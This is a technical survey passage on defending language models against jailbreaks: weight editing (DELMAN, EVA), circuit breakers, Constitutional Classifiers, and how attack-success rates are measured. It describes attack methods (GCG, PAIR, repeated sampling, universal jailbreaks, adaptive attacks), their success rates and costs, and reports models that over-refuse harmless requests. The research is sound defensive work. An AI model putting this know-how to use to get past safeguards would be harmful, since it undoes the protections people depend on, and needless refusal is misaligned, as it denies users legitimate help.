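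Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged, and we want the key (1, 0) to give (0, 1) instead. The gap is (−1, 1), and the formula gives a new weight matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). This matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. A key between the two, (0.8, 0.6), gets 80% of the change, so its output moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). As with DINM, the edit also affects inputs with similar activations.

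In tests with false facts, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, the right answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. ROME edits one fact at a time and only in one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's landmark.

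### The cost of protecting other inputs

MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, makes thousands of changes at once. It drops the requirement that every new key reach its value exactly, and minimises the sum of the squared errors on old and new keys together. The change to the matrix is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the new keys, and R holds the differences between their desired and current outputs. C₀ sets how much the old keys count, and K₁K₁ᵀ sets how much the new ones count. If C₀ is the identity matrix in the example above, the output for the key (1, 0) moves only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), because the update also protects other inputs that use the same direction. The output for (0, 1) again does not change.

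For a single key, the share of the gap that the edit closes is

s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

In the example, s is 1. If ordinary inputs used the direction nine times as heavily, s would be 1/9 and the edit would close 10% of the gap. If they used it a tenth as much, s would be 10 and the edit would close 91%. New keys that point the same way add up, so nine copies of the same key with the same target would close 90% of the gap even if C₀ were the identity matrix.

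Meng and colleagues typically give the old keys the weight of 15,000 ordinary inputs and spread the change over several layers. They inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The edited model gave the new answer for 96.7% of the facts and 89.7% of the paraphrases. When they instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, only 21.0% of the edits held, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

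### How DELMAN ties words to a refusal

DELMAN uses a harmful word in place of a subject's name and a refusal in place of a fact. GPT-4 picks the most harmful word or phrase in each of 200 HarmBench requests and writes five harmless sentences containing it. DELMAN averages the activations for that word or phrase over the five sentences to get the key.

To find the value, gradient descent looks for the output v that minimises

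−log P_v(refusal | q) + λ D_KL(P_v(· | u) ‖ P(· | u))

Here P is the original model, P_v is the same model with v as the layer's output at the harmful word, and q is the harmful request. The text u is a neutral question of the form "What is a bomb?" The first term makes the refusal likely, and the refusal is always "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The second term is a KL penalty on the neutral question, with a weight λ of 0.0625.

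MEMIT's formula then computes the new weights, with C₀ estimated from Wikipedia text and again weighted as 15,000 inputs. Wang and colleagues edit layers 7 and 8 in both their models. They took this choice from research on factual editing, so it isn't evidence of where the models recognise harm.

To handle a new attack, a developer repeats the procedure with new words, starting from the current weights. The formula does not specifically protect earlier edits, since C₀ covers only Wikipedia text. But all the edits push the model toward the same refusal, so they are less likely to conflict than edits that insert different facts.

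### DELMAN compared with LED

The attack success rates below are averages over three attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) and four collections of harmful requests.

| | Vicuna 7B, attack success | Vicuna 7B, MT-Bench | Llama 2 7B, attack success | Llama 2 7B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.1% | 6.77 | 23.2% | 6.89 |
| LoRA | 23.2% | 5.64 | 8.6% | 6.90 |
| LED | 8.8% | 3.70 | 2.6% | 5.80 |
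| DELMAN | 6.7% | 6.84 | 0.1% | 6.31 |

On Vicuna, LED did slightly better on HarmBench, the source of both methods' editing data, with an average attack success rate of 6.0% compared with DELMAN's 8.3%. DELMAN did better on the other three collections, with 6.2% compared with LED's 9.8%, though much of this difference comes from one result, in which GCG succeeded 34% of the time against LED.

DELMAN's larger advantage is in answer quality, but that comparison may be unfair to LED. Wang and colleagues rebuilt LED from its published description because its developers had released no code. Their version lowered Llama 2's MT-Bench score by 1.09 points, whereas Zhao and colleagues had measured a loss of 0.07. Wang and colleagues also criticise DINM for imprecise editing but did not test it.

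### EVA: new attacks and images

*EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends DELMAN to more models and to models that read images. It also makes explicit that the exact mapping from harmful word to refusal is only an ideal, and that the formula used is MEMIT's compromise. For text, the method is otherwise nearly the same, and the results on Vicuna and Llama 2 with stored prompts are DELMAN's figures, apart from rounding.

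The most useful addition is a second test in which the researchers ran the attacks again on the edited models:

| Model | Original model | Edited, stored prompts | Edited, new prompts | MT-Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 6.77 → 6.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 6.89 → 6.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.93 → 7.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 7.79 → 7.44 |
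| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% | 8.82 → 8.48 |

Most of the protection survived, but on Qwen2.5 the new prompts succeeded more than nine times as often as the stored ones, so the stored prompts were misleading for that model. Wang and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but they ran the same three attacks with the same settings as before. Nobody tried to exploit the edit's dependence on a list of words.

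The editing itself took 0.4 hours for Vicuna on one graphics processor, compared with 6.2 hours for LED. EVA works best with one stock refusal. When the researchers used refusals written for each request instead, GCG's success rate against Llama 3.1 rose from 0.8% to 21.3%, while answer quality stayed almost the same. They suggest that such a small edit has too little capacity for many different answers. EVA's refusals therefore lack the explanations and safer alternatives that safe-completion training rewards.

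A model that reads images converts each image into tokens, which its language model processes along with the text. An image may be harmful because of its scene or because of words drawn in it. EVA picks the image token that receives the most attention from the harmful word in the text, and edits the keys of that token and the word together. On pictures that combined a harmful scene with harmful text, attack success fell from 51% to 0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 48% to 3% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 37% to 13% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Scores on three tests of general ability changed little. When the researchers optimised new images against the edited LLaVA, the success rate rose from 0% to 12.5%, still far below the 63.5% for the original model.

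Editing too many image tokens, or the wrong one, can sharply reduce a model's general ability. With one edited token, InternVL kept its score of about 69 on MM-Vet v2, which tests this ability. Editing three tokens cut attack success to zero but also cut the score to 19.7. In Qwen2.5-VL, editing a random image token also stopped every attack but reduced the score from 56.9 to 10.4.

### Carrying safety from English to other languages

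Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in Bengali. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) address this with a related formula that starts from whole requests instead of selected words. They first look for *safety neurons*, feed-forward neurons that respond much more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. The safety neurons for English overlapped more with those for other widely used languages than with those for languages with little training data.

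They then change the weights that feed these neurons, so that a harmful request in another language activates them as it would in English. The change Δ minimises

‖X_h Δ − D‖² + γ‖X_s Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

X_h holds the layer's inputs for harmful requests in the other language, and D the gap between the English activations and the current ones. X_s holds the inputs for harmless requests. The first term closes the gap, the second discourages changes to harmless requests, and the third keeps the whole change small. The solution is

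Δ = (X_hᵀX_h + γX_sᵀX_s + λI)⁻¹ X_hᵀD

As in MEMIT, the inverted matrix includes a term that protects other inputs and shrinks the change. The method then keeps only the strongest components of Δ to avoid fitting noise in a small set of examples. The formula approximates the neurons' response as linear.

Liang and colleagues tested seven small models on 313 harmful requests in each of eight languages. The table gives the number of unsafe answers before and after the edit for three of the models.

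| Language | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 → 0 | 6 → 4 | 16 → 3 |
| Chinese | 61 → 27 | 9 → 3 | 12 → 5 |
| Japanese | 149 → 81 | 79 → 34 | 39 → 9 |
| Bengali | 179 → 144 | 110 → 65 | 98 → 60 |
| Hebrew | 109 → 115 | 39 → 46 | 48 → 24 |

The edit helped in most cases, but the smallest Llama still gave an unsafe answer to 46% of the Bengali requests. Unsafe answers in Hebrew increased slightly on the two Llama models, which could be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. The three models' scores for multilingual mathematics and general knowledge stayed close to the original.

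Preference training was more effective than the weight edit for Qwen2.5 7B. MPO, a method that trains on preferences across languages, reduced the model's unsafe Bengali answers to 25, and adding the edit reduced them to 11. This supports using the edit, which takes little compute, to supplement preference training more than to replace it. The test requests were new, but the editing data included translated requests in every language tested, so the results do not show that the edit works in languages missing from that data. The tests also used plain requests, not adversarial attacks.

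### Words and meaning

An edit tied to harmful-looking words may miss attacks that contain none of them and make the model refuse ordinary questions that do.

Research on editing facts gives good reason to worry about this. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models' answers to factual prompts, then added "not" to the prompts. A model edited to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" also answered "English" when the prompt ended in "is not". All nine editing methods failed this test on all four datasets. The edits had linked the name to the new answer largely regardless of the words in between. Standard tests had not revealed the problem because they included no cases where the new answer would be wrong.

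The evidence on missed attacks is fairly encouraging for DELMAN and EVA. PAIR rewrites prompts, so it tests the edits against a kind of paraphrase. When the researchers ran the attack afresh on the edited Vicuna, it succeeded 6–15% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 75–86% before the edit. However, some rewritten prompts may have kept the harmful word, and neither paper reports results for those separately. Edits based on one category of harm, such as chemical and biological weapons, also reduced attack success in other categories. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the keys of harmful words, which lie close together in their two-dimensional plot. If the keys do point in similar directions, MEMIT's formula would make their edits reinforce one another.

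But the edit may simply make the model refuse more readily. In one experiment, the researchers edited Llama 2 using the third-to-last word of each request instead of the harmful one. GCG then succeeded only 1–3% of the time, almost as rarely as with the harmful words, but the MT-Bench score was 5.09 rather than 6.31. EVA's tests gave a similar result when Llama 2 chose the words instead of GPT-4o. Only 54.5% of the words matched GPT-4o's, yet GCG's success rate rose only from 0.25% to 1.75%, while the MT-Bench score dropped from 6.31 to 5.39. The choice of words seems to matter more for limiting damage to general performance than for stopping attacks, and a low attack success rate is poor evidence that the edit has captured harmful meaning.

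The image experiments show more directly that protection can depend on the form the harmful content takes. After Wang and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-VL using only pictures of harmful words, attacks that used such pictures stopped working, but attacks that depicted the harm as a scene still succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 11% before the edit. The full version of EVA, which uses both kinds of content, reduced the success rate of the scene attacks to 1%.

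The larger gap in the evidence concerns unnecessary refusals. DELMAN's KL penalty covers only one form of neutral question, and the main results for DELMAN, EVA and the multilingual edit don't include an over-refusal test. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a reasoning model trained with GRPO refused 98.67% of 150 harmful prompts, but also 94.67% of 150 harmless prompts written with the same sensitive vocabulary. Ordinary safety training can therefore cause unnecessary refusals, and testing on the harmful prompts alone would not have revealed them.

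An edit might avoid both errors if it responded to intent instead of words. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that a model's internal representation of harmful intent stays stable when the wording changes, so an edit may be able to target that representation. The multilingual method is a partial step toward this because it uses whole requests, but its weak results in Bengali suggest that the representation is less consistent across languages than across changes in wording.

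As long as edits depend on words, developers will have to keep adding them as attackers find new wording. Wang and colleagues tried two series of four successive DELMAN edits on Llama 2, each covering a few categories of harm. Afterwards GCG succeeded 0–10% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 39–46% originally, and earlier edits kept their effect. This is better than DINM's results on most models, but four edits are very few. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to insert up to 2,000 facts into GPT-J one at a time, and the edits increasingly disturbed other facts stored in the model.

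## Circuit breakers, and what a low attack success rate shows

DINM, LED and DELMAN all train a model towards a safe answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead disrupt the hidden states that lead to a harmful answer, without supplying a replacement. Their training changes what the model computes while it processes harmful text, so that its output breaks off or stops making sense.

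The idea is that any successful attack, whatever its form, has to bring the model into hidden states that represent harmful content. A method that acts on those states shouldn't need to know the attack in advance. It can also act at any point in an answer, whereas preference training mostly affects the first few tokens.

### How representation rerouting works

The main version of the method, *representation rerouting*, uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a model that does not refuse. They removed examples that closely resembled the HarmBench requests used for testing. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

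Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so such a request may put it into a refusing state instead of a harmful one. For this model, the researchers included harmful answers in the training data without the requests that led to them. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing refusals during training.

Training compares two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other has small LoRA matrices that training adjusts. Both copies read the same text, which gives an old hidden state h_old and a new one h_new for each token. On harmful text, the loss is

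L_break = max(0, h_old · h_new / (‖h_old‖ ‖h_new‖))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. On the retain set, the loss is the distance between them:

L_keep = ‖h_old − h_new‖

Suppose the old state is (1, 0) and training has moved the new one to (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine and L_break are both 0.6. If training turns the new state further, to (0, 1), the vectors are perpendicular and L_break is zero. At (−0.6, 0.8) the cosine is −0.6, but L_break is still zero, so turning the state past perpendicular doesn't lower the loss. If harmless text had caused the same move from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), L_keep would be 0.89, and training would move the state back toward (1, 0).

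The balance between the losses shifts during training. At step t out of T, the total is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_break + α(t/2T) L_keep

For Llama 3 8B, α is 10 and T is 150. L_break starts with a weight of 10 and L_keep with a weight of 0. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training begins by disrupting harmful states and gives increasing weight to preserving harmless ones. Mistral 7B uses the same schedule with an α of 5. Training either model takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

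Zou and colleagues apply L_break at layers 10 and 20 and add LoRA matrices to layers 0 to 20. Both models have 32 layers, so the last 11 keep their original weights but receive different hidden states. This places the method between whole-model training and layer editing. It changes about two thirds of the layers, far more than DINM or LED, but it trains on the outputs of two chosen layers rather than on the final answer. LED also trains early layers through a loss measured at later layers, though its loss rewards a refusal.

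L_break specifies which direction the hidden state should leave, but not where it should go. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has a vast choice of directions perpendicular to the original one, so the later layers may receive vectors unlike any they have learned to use. Zou and colleagues found that a model under attack commonly begins a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful. DINM also produced such degenerate output, but by accident and on harmless requests too. With circuit breakers, it is acceptable as long as it occurs only on harmful text, although a user would learn more from a refusal. The researchers suggest detecting the disrupted states while the system runs and replacing the answer with a message.

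They also checked whether the hidden states changed as intended. When Llama 3 read the opening of a harmful answer, the cosine similarity between its old and new states fell sharply from layer 10 onwards but hardly changed at layer 5. The drop appeared before the model had written any tokens.

### The original tests

The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench in percent, an MT-Bench score out of 10, and the share of 500 ordinary, non-toxic requests that each model refused. The averages cover nine kinds of attack plus unmodified requests. The adversarially trained Mistral is R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG.

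| | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, adversarially trained | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified requests | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| GCG (optimised wording) | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| TAP-Transfer (branching search) | 17.4 | 2.1 | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
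| Harmful opening already in place | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 10.6 | 3.4 |

Average attack success fell by about 90% on both models, and general answer quality hardly changed. The method worked especially well when the model's answer already had a harmful opening, a case where Qi and colleagues found ordinary safety training weak.

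R2D2, the adversarially trained Mistral, did slightly better against GCG, the attack it had trained on, but much worse against PAIR and TAP-Transfer. CHASE's comparison model, trained on PAIR prompts, had a similarly narrow gain. R2D2 also scored much lower on MT-Bench, but adversarial training may not explain the whole difference, because R2D2 started from a model that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, and the other two did not start from that model.

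Refusals of ordinary requests nearly tripled on Llama 3, from about 11 in 500 to 31. Those requests came from everyday ChatGPT use, and few would sound dangerous, so the refusal rate on borderline prompts could be much higher. XSTest isn't a fair test of this because Zou and colleagues had used it in the retain set.

The protection depends less on the type of attack than on the type of harm, so a developer may not need to foresee every attack but does need examples of the harms they want to prevent. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harmful text, each model resisted requests from its own category well. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against the other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

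The method also worked outside plain text. On 133 harmful requests that came with an image, attacks that optimised the image succeeded 91.0% of the time against the original model and 14.3% against the one with circuit breakers. On 100 requests to take harmful actions through software tools, circuit breakers cut Llama 3's compliance rate from 58% to 8%.

Much of this protection is available without changing the model. Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise harmful hidden states and stopped the answer when a classifier detected one. On Mistral, the better classifier cut the average attack success rate over five of the tests from 80.6% to 14.3%, while circuit breakers cut it to 11.2%. The two methods refused ordinary requests at similar rates. The attackers did not know about the classifier, so the comparison was an easier test for the classifier than for the circuit-breaker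 model.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later overcame twelve defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences and 100% of the time against circuit breakers on HarmBench. Researchers still use circuit breakers as a baseline, and *TraceRouter* (2026) calls them the state of the art for a model that reads images.

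### From a low score to a claim of robustness

An average of 3.8% and a rate of 100% can both be correct, because they measure different things. To get from a low score on a fixed test to the conclusion that a model is robust, one needs four premises:

1. The requests and attacks in the test are representative of those the model will face.
2. The attacker does not adapt to the defence.
3. One attempt per request is what counts.
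4. The grader is right about which answers are harmful.

If all four hold, a model that failed 4% of the time in the test should fail about 4% of the time in use. Each can fail separately, and some failures make one another worse.

### Are the attacks representative?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack success rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Researchers measure both on a sample to estimate something about a wider population. For a language model, the tester has to define that population by stating which answers count as harmful, which requests matter and what the attacker can do. Many papers leave at least one of these unclear.

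The test requests may be a poor sample of harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten prompts about political activities, taken from a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, with the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence of danger, and a low one may only mean that the model refuses requests it should answer.

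The choice of attacks can matter even more, as the Mistral results show. If Zou and colleagues had tested only GCG, hand-written jailbreaks and translated requests, the average attack success rate would have been 8.9% against the adversarially trained model and 8.4% against the model with circuit breakers, and the two defences would have looked equally good. If they had tested only PAIR and TAP-Transfer, the averages would have been 64.3% and 20.4%.

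An average also understates how often an attacker who can choose the method would succeed. PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests against Mistral with circuit breakers, more than twice the average for all ten tests. An attacker who tried all ten would succeed on at least 23.3% of requests, and on as many as 97.8% if no two tests succeeded on the same request. The published rates don't show how much the successes overlap, so the true figure could be anywhere in this range.

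### Does the attacker adapt?

Let s(a, M) be the success rate of attack a against model M. A test with n fixed attacks measures

static score = (1/n) Σ s(aᵢ, M)

An adaptive attacker looks for

adaptive score = max over a in A of s(a, M)

where A contains every attack within that attacker's means. If the tested attacks are among them, the adaptive score can't be lower than the static one, but it can be far higher. A static test therefore gives a lower limit on what a capable attacker can achieve. A high static score is enough to show that a defence is weak, while a low one leaves the question open.

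A low score should raise confidence in a defence less if weak defences often get one too. Suppose that one defence in ten is robust, that all the robust ones score below 5% on a static test, and that 80% of the others do as well. Out of 100 defences, 10 robust and 72 weak ones would pass, so a defence that passes has about a 12% chance of being robust, up from 10% before the test.

The original tests of circuit breakers used much stronger attacks than a list of stored prompts. Some required access to the weights, and two acted on the model's internal vectors, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do. But the attacks were general-purpose, and none was adapted to this particular defence. The researchers had also chosen the training settings using static HarmBench cases, and they limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

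### How many attempts count?

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With a failure rate of 1% per attempt (p = 0.01) and K = 200 attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87. To reduce that chance to 10%, the developer would need a failure rate of about 0.05%, nearly twenty times lower.

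Real attempts are seldom independent with a fixed p, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. For example, a test with one attempt per request can't distinguish between two models that each fail 1% of the time when asked once, even if they fail in different ways. If the first model has a 1% chance of failing on every attempt, 200 attempts per request would succeed on about 87% of requests. If the second always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the others, 200 attempts per request would succeed on 1%.

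Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in Llama 2. As they made its answers more random, the average success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings. But more of the requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, so the share that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) found that the ranking of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini could reverse as the number of attempts grew.

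*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-identical, independent and adaptive attempts produce different curves. Repeating almost the same prompt may add little after a while, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can progress faster than the formula predicts.

The most direct measurement comes from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 50 harmful requests, all of which Llama 2-7B-Chat refused when asked once, and sent each one 100 times unchanged, using the default randomness of a common program for running models. By their strictest automated grader, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 50% of the requests. One researcher, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%. This is a single run on a small, old model, but it shows that a model can refuse every request on the first attempt and still give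 harmful answers to many of them when asked repeatedly.

Unequal numbers of attempts also distort comparisons. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, one attack scored 89% with 392 attempts at each request, and the other scored 31% with one attempt. An attack with only a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time.

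Whether an attacker can make 200 attempts depends on the system. The operator of a commercial service can limit or ban an account that keeps sending harmful requests, but nobody can do this to a person who runs a downloaded model.

### Is the grader right?

A grader has a true-positive rate, the share of harmful answers that it catches, and a false-positive rate, the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. If α is the real success rate, the expected measured rate is

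E[ASR] = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a grader that is 80% accurate on each. If the grader misses more of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags more of the second's safe ones, the measured rates can be 46% and 60%. The second system then looks less safe because of its writing style.

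When a defence changes how a model writes, a grader validated on fluent answers may perform differently on text that begins harmfully and turns into nonsense. Zou and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the grader's judgements by hand.

False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 87% of requests after 200 attempts at each. In the experiment with 100 repeated requests, a check for refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 100%, a trained classifier 80%, and the strictest grader 50%. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

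The choice of grader can reverse the ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into languages with little training data was the most successful attack according to the phrase check, at 96.0%, and the least successful according to the strictest grader, at 2.7%. On Vicuna, many of the answers that the classifier's scorer had selected only translated the request back into English. The trained classifier gave a fiction-based attack 0%, while the strictest grader gave it 37.3%, so the two graders differed in more than leniency.

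An automated judge flagged 6,642 answers from four models as harmful, but human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) rated only 1,437 of them, about 22%, as harmful. Other widely used judges performed only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. The answers are harder to judge than ordinary test data because one judge had already flagged them all as harmful.

These errors mostly exaggerate the success of attacks, but that doesn't make a low score safer to rely on. A claim of robustness depends on how many harmful answers the judge passed as safe, and the study can't show this because people labelled only the answers the judge had flagged.

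### Raising the attacker's cost

A supporter of circuit breakers can accept all of this and still defend the method. Few security measures stop every attacker, and a safeguard that turns minutes of work into days will stop people who lack time, money or skill. On this view, a defence should be judged by how much effort it adds to an attack, and it can be worthwhile even if a determined expert always gets through.

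Measurements on commercial systems support part of this reply. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, but also reports that testers found weaknesses in every system they examined. In May 2026, the Institute's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

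*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures the cost of an attack in dollars. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models, looking for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. For Grok 4.5, it cost $58 to find one that worked in every tested field. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These costs are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools. An expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks on some models.

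The results cover whole systems, often with filters around the model, so they do not show how much of the cost of an attack comes from changes to the weights. Protection can also be much stronger on some topics than others. Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. An attacker who only needs some capable model will choose the one that is cheapest to break, so making one model expensive to break prevents less harm while another of similar ability can be broken for $58.

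A developer needs more than a measure of the effort an attack takes to show that increasing that effort reduces harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe evidence that could show this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Experts first write a set of requests that someone planning serious harm would need answered. A red team at least as skilled and motivated as the expected attackers then tries to get the answers, and the developer records how many requests each member fulfils over time. Combining these results with a separate estimate of how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend gives the expected increase in harm from releasing the model.

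Suppose that, of 100 would-be attackers, 60 would spend up to 5 hours trying to get past the safeguards, 30 would spend up to 50 hours, and 10 would spend up to 500. A safeguard that takes 10 minutes to break stops none, one that takes 7 hours stops 60, and one that takes 70 hours stops 90. But the people who matter most may be patient. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and seven extra hours would deter few people prepared to spend that long.

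The attacker's total time also depends on whether each question needs a new jailbreak. If a plan needs answers to 50 questions and each takes 7 hours, the total is 350 hours. With a universal jailbreak, the total may be only 7 hours.

For circuit breakers, this evidence is largely missing. Zou and colleagues reported success rates for particular attacks, not the time or money an attacker would need. A direct test would give the same red team equal time with the original and modified models, and plot the share of requests each fulfilled against the hours spent. The method would have real value if the curves stayed far apart for hundreds of hours, even if both eventually reached 100%, but very little if they met after an afternoon. Even with such results, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges, researchers still need better ways to relate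 the difficulty of an attack to the overall risk.

Attacking a model can also get easier after release, because once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can copy it with little effort. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the developer to keep testing, watch for new attacks, and repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes a set limit. A company that runs its own model can do this. Once a developer has released the weights, it can still publish a better version, but it can't change or withdraw the copies people already have.

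## Constitutional Classifiers: filtering outside the model

A runtime filter does not change a model's weights, so the company running the model can replace the filter without retraining the model. The self-examination filter in the LED tests had the model judge its own answers, whereas Anthropic trained separate models to do the filtering. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these models to guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

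The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks. Someone without expertise who wanted to make such a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that works once would therefore help that person little, while a universal one would help about as much as a model with no safeguards.

### From written rules to training data

The method starts with a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language. Constitutional AI used such rules to help train the assistant itself, while this method uses them to generate training data for the classifiers that monitor the assistant. The rules describe both permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Sharma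 and colleagues found the permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal.

A model without harmlessness training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. To address mismatched generalisation, the developers then translate and paraphrase the examples and combine them with known types of jailbreak, so that the same content appears in many forms. An automated attacker adds further examples, and harmless text from contractors helps keep the classifiers from flagging too much.

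The developers fine-tune language models on these data to produce the classifiers. To cover a new danger or permit something they had forbidden, they edit the rules, generate new data and retrain.

### Stopping an answer partway through

The first system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and can block it before the model answers. The output classifier reads only the answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

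Training uses the loss

L = λ L_next + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the estimated probability, after t tokens, that it is harmful. BCE equals −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so recognising a harmful answer early lowers the classifier's loss. L_next, weighted by λ, is the ordinary next-token loss and keeps the classifier close to a normal language model.

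Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates at four points in an answer are 0.02, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.71. The system stops at the fourth point, when the user has already seen the text up to the third. A harmless answer with a single mistaken estimate of 0.71 would end in the same way, even if all the later estimates were low. Training therefore moves gradually from the current estimate to the highest one so far:

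p = (1 − ω) p_t + ω max(p₁, …, p_t)

The value of ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. By the end, one false alarm early in a harmless answer raises the loss at every later token as well.

A filter can also fail because of bugs in the software around it. During testing, one attack seemed to be a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that a bug had let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

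### The human testing programme

Anthropic invited 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants, to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten weapons-related questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions their jailbreak worked on. Anthropic told them how the system was built and let them resubmit after feedback, so they could adapt their attacks. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as answers from a model without safety training.

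The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no tester succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

They believe many of the successes were also less useful than they looked. Testers found it easier to exploit the grading than the classifiers, often by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that scored points for their length.

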